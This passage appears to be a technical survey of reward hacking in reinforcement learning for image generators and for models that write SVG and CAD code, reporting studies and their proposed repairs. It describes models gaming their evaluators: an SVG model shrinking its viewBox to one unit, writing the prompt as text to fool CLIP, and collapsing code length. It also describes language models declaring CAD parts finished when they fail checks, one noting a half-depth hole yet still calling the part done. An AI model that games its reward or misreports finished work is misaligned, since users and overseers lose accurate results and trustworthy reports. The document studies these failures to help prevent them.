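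HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. ImageReward is built on BLIP, another model that relates pictures to text.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a choice depends only on the separate quality of each picture. This lets the finished model score one picture without comparing it with another, but it is also why such scores miss a loss of variety among pictures.

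The formula also hides minority tastes. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a glossy portrait to a matte one. The glossy version scores about 0.41 higher, and a generator that maximises the score will make every portrait glossy, even though 40 percent of people prefer matte.

Preference models are useful for choosing among ordinary pictures. *ImageReward* (2023) tested three of them by having each select the picture it scored highest out of 64 from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early public generator. People preferred ImageReward's picks to the generator's normal output 73 percent of the time, PickScore's 72 percent and HPS's 67 percent. Training the generator on the same scores gave smaller gains, with win rates of 58, 57 and 53 percent. The gains may have been smaller only because training raised the score less. The average ImageReward score was 1.34 for the pictures it had picked and 0.61 for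 those from the generator trained on it.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that a preference model trained on a finite set of human choices is accurate only for pictures like those in the set. Nobody compared the strange pictures that a generator makes after a thousand training updates, but the model still gives each one a score. The airflow surrogates have the same weakness, though a typical preference model has no equivalent of NeuralFoil's confidence score.

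### Four rewards and the same broken bodies

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. The full training schedule was about 3,000 steps.

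Tuning for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt fell. Tuning for Grounding DINO and ORM had nearly the opposite effect. It led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism, and the aesthetic and preference scores fell. The combined reward gave steadier improvements, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

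Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS-trained model because its measurements began to collapse soon afterward. A developer would notice such a collapse, but the earlier stage is harder to catch because the reward was still rising as the objects got worse.

Images tuned to each of the four rewards contained flaws, which researchers call artifacts. These included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

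To find out why training did not remove them, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one that people had marked as free of artifacts and one they had marked as flawed. A good evaluator should score the clean picture higher. The table shows how often several evaluators did, with a tie counting as half a correct answer. MANIQA is a general measure of image quality, and UnifiedReward is the rating model that GDRO's developers used to correct the text-reading score.

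| Evaluator | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS was little better than chance at scoring clean pictures above flawed ones. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", it gave the clean picture 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299. MANIQA and the aesthetic score did worse than chance, so training on either could encourage artifacts. Grounding DINO and ORM had similar accuracy to HPS for a different reason. They gave both pictures the same score about 70 percent of the time, but when the scores differed, the clean picture usually scored higher.

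### A question about artifacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own evaluator. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

A program uses about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question given to the vision-language model, which needs no training. The program finds pictures that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model suggest why, tries revised questions and keeps the best. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used for this tuning, so the accuracy of 0.80 may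 be somewhat inflated.

They then added ArtifactReward to the existing rewards and trained the generators again. The table gives results for HPS on Janus-Pro-1B and the larger Janus-Pro-7B. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, did the scoring.

| Generator | Reward | Realism | Aesthetic score | Agreement with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None (original) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
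| 1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 7B | None (original) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 7B | HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

On the small generator, ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which is a reasonable trade-off for more realistic pictures.

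The results in the table also don't fully fit their account of the damage. GPT-4o rated the small generator's pictures as more realistic after tuning with HPS alone than before, despite the garish colours. Realism clearly fell only for the larger generator, from 0.55 to 0.47. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps.

### Nearly the same face for every prompt

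A generator can also score well on a preference model by making every picture in one favoured style. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They measured it with 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones.

For faces, the prompts specify different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each generated face into a list of 512 numbers, v, and the measure is the average similarity over all pairs of faces:

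similarity = average of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

Identical faces score 1, so a lower average means more variety. The style measure matches generated pictures to real artworks and estimates how much of the collection the generator could cover. Layout variety is 1 minus the average overlap between objects' positions in different pictures for the same prompt. Tone variety is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

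The table shows results for FLUX.1 after training with Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, SRPO, or Chen and colleagues' repair, D²-Align. HPS was the only reward except in the row that adds CLIP.

| Training | HPS | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
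| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS but lost the most variety, with style coverage falling to a quarter of the original. Because the prompts explicitly asked for different things, this loss of variety is also a failure to follow instructions. A user might request a dim, low-contrast photograph and get a bright, glossy one.

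People noticed the loss too. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators 80 sets of pictures and asked which model best produced the requested variety without repetition. For tone, the evaluators chose Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent, the original generator 26.7 percent and D²-Align 33.7 percent.

### Correcting a bias towards gloss

D²-Align changes the score itself. HPS compares a numerical encoding of the picture with one of the prompt and gives a high score when the two point in similar directions. It tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, which suggested that shifting the prompt's encoding could counteract the bias.

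Instead of choosing words by hand, they learn a shift, b. If e is the encoding of the prompt, the program normalises e + b and e − b to get e₊ and e₋, and scores the picture against

ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋).

The program first holds the generator fixed and spends 3,000 steps finding the b that gives the generator's own pictures the highest scores. These pictures come from before reward training, so b presumably makes the score more favourable to their ordinary look. The program then fixes b and trains the generator for 20 steps.

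Such short training might explain why the images stayed varied, since Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps and reached a higher HPS. But the Flow-GRPO run that used both HPS and CLIP ended at the same HPS as D²-Align, 0.343, and its images were less varied on all four measures. When Chen and colleagues added the learned shift to DanceGRPO, style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and face similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.278. This is weaker evidence because HPS also fell, to 0.319, which is close to its value before training.

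### Penalising only suspicious scores

A KL penalty normally applies to every picture, including those whose high scores are deserved. GARDO, the method that He and colleagues developed, applies it only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It measures suspicion by

U(x) = w(R(x)) − average of w(R₁(x)) and w(R₂(x)).

R is the reward used in training, R₁ is the aesthetic score and R₂ is ImageReward. The function w gives the share of other pictures in the batch that picture x outscores. If a picture beats 95 percent of the batch on R but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two, its suspicion is 0.95 minus the average of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.70. If it beats 90 percent on all three, its suspicion is zero. The penalty applies only to about the most suspicious tenth of the pictures.

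GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one at least every 100 steps, which speeds up learning but weakens the protection against gradual drift. To preserve variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar image in its group.

The main experiments used GenEval and the text-reading score as rewards, and preference models as checks. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. The training did not use HPSv3, a newer version of HPS.

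| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Models trained with GARDO learned as much as those trained without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. GARDO preserved variety less well with DiffusionNFT, the faster training method, where the HPSv3 score rose to 12.17 but diversity fell to 14.57, about a third below the original. After also training FLUX.1 on an HPS reward, He and colleagues report better results than Flow-GRPO on other preference scores.

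The GARDO paper lists the aesthetic score and ImageReward among its unseen measures, although both influence the penalty, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. A more basic limitation is that GARDO can detect a bad score only if the other models disagree with it. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture in most pairs, and ImageReward was higher for it in nearly a third. An image with a duplicated limb could therefore escape the penalty.

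He and colleagues also found a simpler partial remedy, which is to stop dividing by the spread of the scores in each group when computing Flow-GRPO's advantages. Preference scores for similar pictures are often almost equal, and the division makes training treat a meaningless difference as a large one. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, just as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would. In training on the text-reading reward, leaving out the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the original 9.70.

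### Discounting fragile scores

Some training methods follow the gradient of the preference score directly back into the generator. This is fast, but small changes to a picture's pixels can raise the score without visibly improving it. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the picture:

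r̃(x) = min r(x + ε) over ‖ε‖ < ρ ≈ r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

The gradient ∇r(x) is the change to the pixels that raises the score fastest. RSA-FT takes a small step of size ρ in the opposite direction and trains on the reduced score. Suppose one picture scores 0.36 but drops to 0.28 after the step, while another scores 0.33 and drops to 0.32. RSA-FT favours the second picture because it scores higher after the step, whereas ordinary training favours the first. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's settings.

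While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS, Kim and Sim tracked how far the HPS score dropped after such a step. As this drop grew, PickScore tended to fall (correlation −0.80), and so did ImageReward (−0.67). The drop and the other two scores all changed during training, so the correlations alone do not show that fragile HPS scores caused the decline.

The results after training are more persuasive. AlignProp raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of reward hacking. With RSA-FT, PickScore rose to 21.53 and HPS to 32.02, even though RSA-FT was making HPS harder to exploit. RSA-FT produced much smaller gains for a stronger method, ReFL, whose PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13. RSA-FT does not address biases that survive small changes, and a preference for glossy skin might well be one of them.

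### Retraining the evaluator during the run

A fixed preference model keeps the same errors however often the generator exploits them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead update the evaluator in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, much as CycleGAN trains its discriminators alongside its translators. They noticed that existing preference models often gave low scores to good reference pictures. When the generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, their method, Adv-GRPO, retrains the last layers of PickScore to score the references higher and the generator's pictures lower.

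On Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO reached 22.78 on PickScore, compared with 22.82 for ordinary Flow-GRPO and 21.70 for the original model. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO blocked most of the gain, leaving PickScore at 21.84. With legible text as the reward, accuracy was 0.80 with the penalty and 0.91 without it. The penalty lowered scores far less in the *DualHeads* comparison, perhaps because its strength differed.

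In another version, Mao and colleagues dropped the preference model. They attached a small classifier to DINO, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures, and trained it to tell references from generated pictures. The generator's reward was higher when the classifier classified its output as a reference, and the score covered both the whole picture and random patches. PickScore rose only to 21.90, but GenEval improved from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69.

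Another generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference images, eight for each prompt. Adv-GRPO therefore partly trains one generator to resemble another, and any fault in the references becomes part of the target.

### Combining several rewards

If preference models make different errors, several together should be harder for a generator to exploit than one. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards. CLIP predicted human choices correctly 60 percent of the time, HPS 73 percent, and two newer models, ICT and HP, 88 percent each. Ba and colleagues had introduced ICT and one of the two test collections in earlier work, so the comparison may favour ICT.

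Adding the four scores with equal weights produced uneven progress. The trained generator beat the original on HPS for 83 percent of prompts, but on the other three rewards for only 47 to 52 percent. HPS was apparently the easiest to raise and dominated the training. Changing the weights helped only slightly.

Ba and colleagues blame part of the problem on using the same target for every prompt. An image of a bare grey wall may never score as highly as one of a sunset, so pushing it towards the same score rewards the generator for adding things the prompt didn't ask for.

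The proposed repair, PG-OT, sets a separate target for each prompt. It first makes 50 pictures and keeps those that no other picture beats, a set called the Pareto front. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. With two rewards, PG-OT would keep pictures scoring (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.9), because each is better on one reward, and drop one scoring (0.6, 0.5). Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards the front, using optimal transport to find the shortest overall route.

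GPT-4o also inspects pictures at intervals during training. If it finds early signs of collapse, the program removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier saved version. In these experiments, only the ICT and HP rewards remained. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 percent of 200 test cases.

Average scores can hide damage to some pictures, so Ba and colleagues counted how many improved or deteriorated on all four rewards at once.

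| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best-performing weighted sum | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| PG-OT | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, about 6 percent of pictures would fall in each column. PG-OT does better, but most of its pictures still gain on some rewards and lose on others. Training on HP alone did about as well as the best weighted sum, which suggests that the accuracy of the reward models matters at least as much as their number.

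### Which gains people confirmed

All the scores for these repairs come from other models, which may share the reward model's errors. Several teams also asked people to choose between pairs of pictures. The table shows how often people preferred the repaired generator's pictures.

| Repair | Evaluators | Against the original generator | Against unrepaired reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | None | – | – |
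| GARDO | None | – | – |
| RSA-FT | 17 | Not tested | 57–68% |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | 12 | 73% on aesthetics, under half on quality | 70% on quality |
| Adv-GRPO with DINO | 12 | 72% on aesthetics | 94% on quality |
| PG-OT | 10 | 76% | 74% (HPS), 61% (HP) |

People labeled the artifacts in Hong and colleagues' test pairs, but only models evaluated the generators after training. The rise in realism from 0.45 to 0.58 is therefore based on GPT-4o's evaluation.

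The study by Mao and colleagues provides direct evidence from human ratings of reward hacking on a preference model. People rated image quality, which included freedom from distortion, lower after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore than before it. Adv-GRPO reduced the decline, but with PickScore as the starting evaluator, its images still lost to the original model's on quality. The version based on DINO beat the original model on aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt. It also won more than 70 percent of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against a generator trained only to copy the Qwen-Image reference images, so imitation cannot explain the whole gain.

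It is unclear how many judgments these percentages are based on. The main text reports 12,000, while the appendix describes 300. If the 300 covered all ten comparisons in the study, each percentage would be based on about 30 judgments, and a 70 percent win rate would be fairly weak evidence.

Kim and Sim say their own study was too small for firm conclusions. The results for PG-OT are stronger, with 300 prompts. In both those results and the model scores, PG-OT's closest rival was training on HP alone.

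To compare picture quality, Chen and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the best of five pictures, one from each model. They chose D²-Align's picture 48 percent of the time overall, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Its share was 62 percent for detail but only 29 percent for colour.

Only Chen and colleagues also asked people about variety, which the other studies' comparisons of individual pairs could not measure.

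## Drawings and machine parts written as code

When the task is to copy a given picture or machine part, a program can compare the output with the original directly, instead of using a preference model to predict what people would like. Language models now attempt such tasks by writing code that draws the picture or builds the part. Evaluators score the results with exact measurements, but models can still exploit whatever those measurements leave out.

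SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for drawings. An SVG file lists shapes, such as a circle with a given centre, radius and colour, and a program called a renderer turns the list into pixels. Designers use the format for logos, icons and diagrams because they can enlarge a drawing without blurring it and edit each shape separately.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained language models to turn pictures into SVG code. They first taught the models to predict each next token, or fragment of code, using 1.7 million pictures paired with code. This stage teaches a model the grammar of SVG but doesn't render the code it produces. A wrong digit therefore counts as one wrong token whether it shifts a speck or moves the largest shape off the page.

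The second stage, RLRF (reinforcement learning from rendering feedback), scores the rendered drawing. The model writes 64 programs for each input picture, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Like DDPO, this doesn't require the score's derivative, which suits code because tokens can't change by tiny amounts.

The main score for a drawing is

R_img = 1 − average squared difference between the two pictures' pixels,

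limited to the range from −1 to 1. Before the comparison, the program subtracts each picture's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Further terms compare edges, general visual features and the length of the code, and the reward is a weighted sum of them all.

RLRF improved the models considerably. On a difficult test set, it cut the pixel error of the larger of two general models from 8.60 to 4.01. That model's code had been about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference code on average, and after RLRF it was only 248 tokens longer. But during development the models also learned three ways to raise the reward without drawing better.

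### A drawing one unit wide

An SVG file can specify a viewBox, the rectangle of the drawing's coordinate system that the renderer displays. RLRF originally used the viewBox in the model's own code to set the resolution of the rendered picture. One model learned to write a viewBox one unit wide and one unit high, which produced a picture with almost no pixels. RLRF then shrank the input picture to match. Both pictures lost most of their detail, so they looked alike and the score was high.

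Subtracting the mean may have made this worse. If both pictures shrink to a single grey pixel, subtracting the mean leaves zero in each. If the code also avoids dividing by a standard deviation of zero, the difference is zero and the score is a perfect 1, whatever the drawings showed.

Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the fault by always rendering at the size and proportions of the input picture. The tests of Cheney's soft robots had a similar fault, because the number of cells in a robot's body set the time step of the simulation. In both cases the design determined how precisely the evaluator measured it. Setting the resolution in advance prevents this and is a more thorough repair than banning small viewBoxes.

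### A reward for short code

Long SVG code is hard to edit, so RLRF includes a reward for brevity:

R_len = 1 − [max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref]².

L is the length of the model's code in tokens, and L_ref is the length of the reference code. The program also limits this reward to the range from −1 to 1. If the model's code is as long as the reference, the fraction is 1/2 and the reward is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If it is half as long, the fraction is zero and the reward is 1.

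| Length compared with the reference | Length reward |
|---|---|
| 2 times | −1 |
| 1.5 times | 0 |
| Equal | 0.75 |
| 0.75 times | 0.94 |
| 0.5 times | 1 |
| 0.1 times | 1 |

In some runs the code became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the reward keeps rising as the code shrinks below half the reference length. In their printed formula, however, the max term is zero below that point, so the reward stays at 1. Without the max, the reward still wouldn't keep rising, but would peak at half the reference length and fall to 0.75 for an empty file. The training code may have differed from the printed formula.

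The printed formula could still lead to a collapse. As long as most of the 64 programs are longer than half the reference, the shorter ones tend to get above-average length rewards, so training shifts the model towards shorter code. The length reward does not stop this shift at the halfway point. Only the picture scores counteract it, and how strongly depends on the weights. If the length reward and the picture score had equal weight, cutting the code from the reference length to half would gain 0.25, which would raise the total reward whenever the picture score fell by less than 0.25. With a weight of 0.1 on length, the gain would be only 0.025.

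They also tried a fixed reward of −1 for anything below half the reference length. With this rule, the reward falls from its best value, almost 1, at 51 percent of the reference length to its worst, −1, at 49 percent. They found it more stable to start with a weight of 0.1 on the length reward and increase it gradually, once the model could draw better. The final models' code was close to the reference length on average, so the picture scores evidently kept the code from getting much shorter. Another option would be to give the full reward at the reference length and nothing extra for shorter code, which would remove the incentive to cut it further.

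Rodriguez and colleagues also ran RLRF without a KL penalty. They report that the reward rose further than with one and training remained stable. Because the reward has known loopholes, a higher reward is weak evidence for dropping this safeguard, although scores on their separate tests of picture accuracy did improve.

*GVR-Coder* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn documents and meeting notes into SVG diagrams. A vision-language model checks each diagram for six kinds of defect, such as overlapping elements and text that runs out of its box, and the visual reward is (6 − number of defects)/6. The researchers expected this reward to favour very simple diagrams, which have fewer opportunities for defects, so they added a complexity reward. It is 1 if the diagram has at least 80 percent as many elements as the reference, and falls in proportion below that.

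Suppose the reference diagram has 50 elements. A diagram with 10 elements and no defects gets a visual reward of 1 and a complexity reward of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. A diagram with 45 elements and two defects gets a visual reward of 0.67 and a complexity reward of 1, for a higher total of 1.67. The complexity reward counts elements without checking that each is useful, so a model could in principle raise its score by adding hidden or duplicate shapes.

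### The request written on the picture

In another version of RLRF, the model drew from a written description instead of a picture. There was no original image to compare with, so CLIP scored how well the drawing matched the description. The model learned to use SVG's text command to write the description on the picture, and CLIP gave these pictures high scores. This resembles the misspelled number words in generated images, but it is easier here because the model can copy the prompt as text instead of painting each letter.

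Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements from the code before rendering it for the evaluator. They also added a vision-language model to judge whether the drawing matches the description. Deleting text works for icons and scenes but would not suit a poster or a labelled diagram. A model could also avoid the deletion by drawing letters as curves, and the judge may not prevent this, since writing in a picture can mislead vision-language models too.

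After the model was trained on captions of photographs, its average score for matching the description rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. A larger version of the model that had supplied the training reward gave these scores, so the two may share some errors. The CLIP score also rose, from 22.50 to 24.42.

### How much two solids overlap

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs build machine parts through a series of operations, such as extruding a rectangle into a plate and cutting a hole through it. Language models often write these operations in CadQuery, a library for the programming language Python. Running the code produces a solid, which the evaluator can compare with a reference part. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

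IoU = volume that both solids occupy / volume that at least one of them occupies.

Identical solids in the same position have an IoU of 1, and solids that don't touch have an IoU of 0.

A hypothetical steel plate measures 100 by 60 by 8 mm and has four bolt holes 6 mm across. Without the holes, its volume would be 48,000 mm³. Each hole removes π × 3² × 8, or about 226 mm³, so all four remove 905 mm³. If a model leaves out the holes, its plate and the intended one have a shared volume of 47,095 mm³ and a combined volume of 48,000 mm³. Dividing the first by the second gives an IoU of 0.98, even though the model's plate can't be bolted in place.

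| Output | IoU |
|---|---|
| Correct holes, but the plate is 0.15 mm too thick | 0.982 |
| No holes | 0.981 |
| Four holes, all in the wrong places | 0.962 |
| Holes in the right places but only 5 mm deep | 0.993 |

Misplaced holes score worse than no holes, because they remove material that should be there and leave material that should not. For this plate, drilling a hole raises the IoU only if slightly more than half of the hole overlaps its correct position, which requires placing it within about 2.4 mm. A model trained on IoU alone would therefore score better by leaving out any hole it couldn't place that accurately.

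Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) also show in *CADENA* that a solid made from the wrong basic shapes can have a high IoU. For example, a prism with 24 sides fills 99 percent of the cylinder around it, but an engineer can't change its diameter by editing one number. They also note that a gear with one tooth too few is almost indistinguishable from the correct gear by volume.

Average IoU can also mislead, because programs that fail to produce a solid have no IoU and are often left out. An earlier system, cadrille, had a published average IoU of 47.6 percent on a collection of real mechanical parts. When Kabisov and colleagues counted only cases where both the target and the output were proper closed solids, the average rose to 67.0 percent with no change to the system.

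Despite these faults, IoU worked well as a reward for CADENA, a model that rebuilds a scanned or stored shape as a CAD program, one operation at a time. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, with the IoU after each operation as the reward. On the same collection of mechanical parts, its average IoU rose from 75.2 to 88.2 percent, and the share of invalid outputs fell from 12.0 to 0.7 percent. The Generalized Match Score (GMS), which was not used in training, also rose from 63.4 to 73.7. GMS compares the directions of surfaces as well as their positions, so it can distinguish the prism from the cylinder.

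When Kabisov and colleagues trained a model with GMS as the reward, the GMS rose, but IoU and the average distance between surfaces did not improve, and the results on real mechanical parts became markedly worse. They kept IoU as the reward and used GMS only for testing.

### Rewarding code that runs

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConCAD* that rewarding a model for code that runs pushes it towards trivial shapes, such as a plain cube. The reward seems sensible because many programs written by an untrained model crash. But a model can earn it with a cube, which takes one short command that hardly ever fails, whatever part the user wanted. The paper does not report how often this happened.

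Their system, ConCAD, writes a CAD program from a single picture of a part. It combines three rewards:

R = 0.1 × R_exec + 0.3 × R_con + 1.0 × R_iou.

R_exec is 1 if the code runs and produces a solid with some volume, and 0 otherwise. R_con is the share of design relations in the reference code, such as mirrored features and proportions, that a text search also finds in the model's code. R_iou is the generated solid's IoU with the reference part.

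Suppose a cube has an IoU of 0.4 with a bracket and matches none of the relations. Its reward is 0.1 + 0 + 0.4, or 0.5. A proper attempt that matches 80 percent of the relations and has an IoU of 0.7 earns 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.7, or 1.04. A program that matches the same relations but crashes because of a typing error still earns 0.24, so training can favour it over a crashing program that matches none.

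ConCAD resizes both solids to a standard scale before measuring the overlap, because one picture doesn't show how large a part is. A plate with the right shape but twice the intended size can therefore get a full score.

Zhai and colleagues tested the combination with a separate measure of geometric relations, which checks whether surfaces in the finished solid are parallel, are symmetrical or share an axis as they should. All the versions in the table started from the same model.

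| Reward | Code that failed | IoU | Geometric relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1% | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Running code and IoU | 1% | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Running code and relations in the code | 1% | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| All three | 0% | 0.734 | 0.913 |

Rewarding the relations without the IoU produced parts that were well organised but the wrong shape. The full combination did best on every measure, but the gains were small and the table has no error margins. On a harder collection of parts, the IoU rose more clearly, from 0.443 to 0.507, but 23 percent of programs still failed.

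The geometric measure also covers only programs that run, so it can rank a model that almost never produces a part above a far more reliable one. For an untrained model, 98 percent of the programs failed, but the rest scored 0.850, higher than the 0.837 of CAD-Coder, a specialised system whose programs failed only 2 percent of the time.

### Parts declared finished

Engineers who ask a general-purpose model for a part usually have no reference solid to compare it with, only a written specification and the model's statement that the part is done. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured how often this statement is wrong.

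The researchers wrote 13 specifications for parts such as flanges, washers and stepped shafts, with 122 automatic checks of dimensions, holes and volume. Four models from three companies attempted each part three times under each procedure, which gives 156 attempts per procedure. A silent failure is a valid solid that the model declares finished but that fails at least one check.

In the single-shot procedure, the model wrote one program and received no measurements. It declared 153 of the 156 parts finished, but 22 of the 156 attempts (14.1 percent) were silent failures. Another 33 of the declared parts were not valid solids, a fault that a user would notice sooner.

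In a second procedure, a program ran the code and reported the solid's measurements, but not whether they met the specification. The model could declare the part finished only after receiving measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, or 3.2 percent. To separate the effect of the measurements from that of the rule, Rodrigues and colleagues also ran the procedure without the rule.

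| Procedure | Silent failures | Share of declared parts that were correct | Share of all attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 22 of 156 | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements, no rule | 14 of 156 | 68% | 64% |
| Measurements required before finishing | 5 of 156 | 96% | 78% |

The rule made declarations much more trustworthy. Its effect on silent failures alone is less certain, because the difference between 14 and 5 could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models were run without the rule three months after they were run with it. The rule also doesn't force a model to act on what it measures. One model made a bushing, a cylindrical sleeve, whose central hole stopped after 15 of its 30 mm. In its final reply, the model noted that the hole was half the required length but still declared the part finished.

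An early version of the checks measured the width of each hole but not its depth, so a plate 8 mm thick passed with four holes only 5 mm deep. Rodrigues and colleagues then added checks of depth, position and balance and regraded 519 stored attempts. 18 passes became failures, and no failure became a pass. In the invented plate above, the same mistake in hole depth leaves the IoU at 0.993.

Some of the failures are disputable. The specification for an L-shaped bracket had two reasonable readings and accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the study's main procedures. Without that task, the rates are 11.1 percent for single-shot attempts and 1.4 percent with the rule. The remaining failures were mostly gross errors, and halving every tolerance changed no verdict.

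These results show weak checks and false claims of completion, but not reward hacking, because nobody had trained the models against these checks. They do suggest what a model trained that way could exploit. If the early checks had been the reward, a plate with shallow holes would have received the maximum score, and training would not have favored deeper holes.

### Changing a dimension

A CAD program has named dimensions so that engineers can reuse it. Someone who needs a wider flange changes the flange radius and expects the rest of the part to stay correct. A comparison with one reference solid can't test this, because it uses only one value of each dimension.

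*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) ran the same program with several values of one dimension. Each version had to be a valid solid, change in the intended way and leave protected features unchanged. In one generated flange, the program wrongly tied the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes to the flange radius. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 for the reference part under the same load.

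Eight models each wrote programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids, and only 432 of those met the stated engineering requirements. The best model passed the test of changing dimensions on 41.4 percent of parts. Several of the models were about a year old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, valid solids were often not usable parts, which is a reason to test for both.

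The models did much better when Singh and colleagues gave them a working CAD program and asked for one change, with success rates from 59 to 72 percent. These tests also measured whether the rest of the part stayed the same, so a model couldn't pass if it made the requested change but damaged a mounting hole.

### Combining shape, dimensions and strength

An evaluator with several checks has to combine them somehow, and a plain average lets a strong result on one make up for a failure on another. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, use the harmonic mean instead. If g is the score for the overall shape and s is the score for the specified dimensions, the combined score is

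2gs / (g + s),

or zero if either score is zero. For a connector with 44 specified dimensions, two systems got every dimension right but scored only 0.265 for shape. A plain average would be 0.63, and the harmonic mean is 0.42. The best system in their September 2026 results, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61 percent over 100 tasks. The shape score has its own flaw, since two identical shapes can score differently if their programs divide the surface into different faces.

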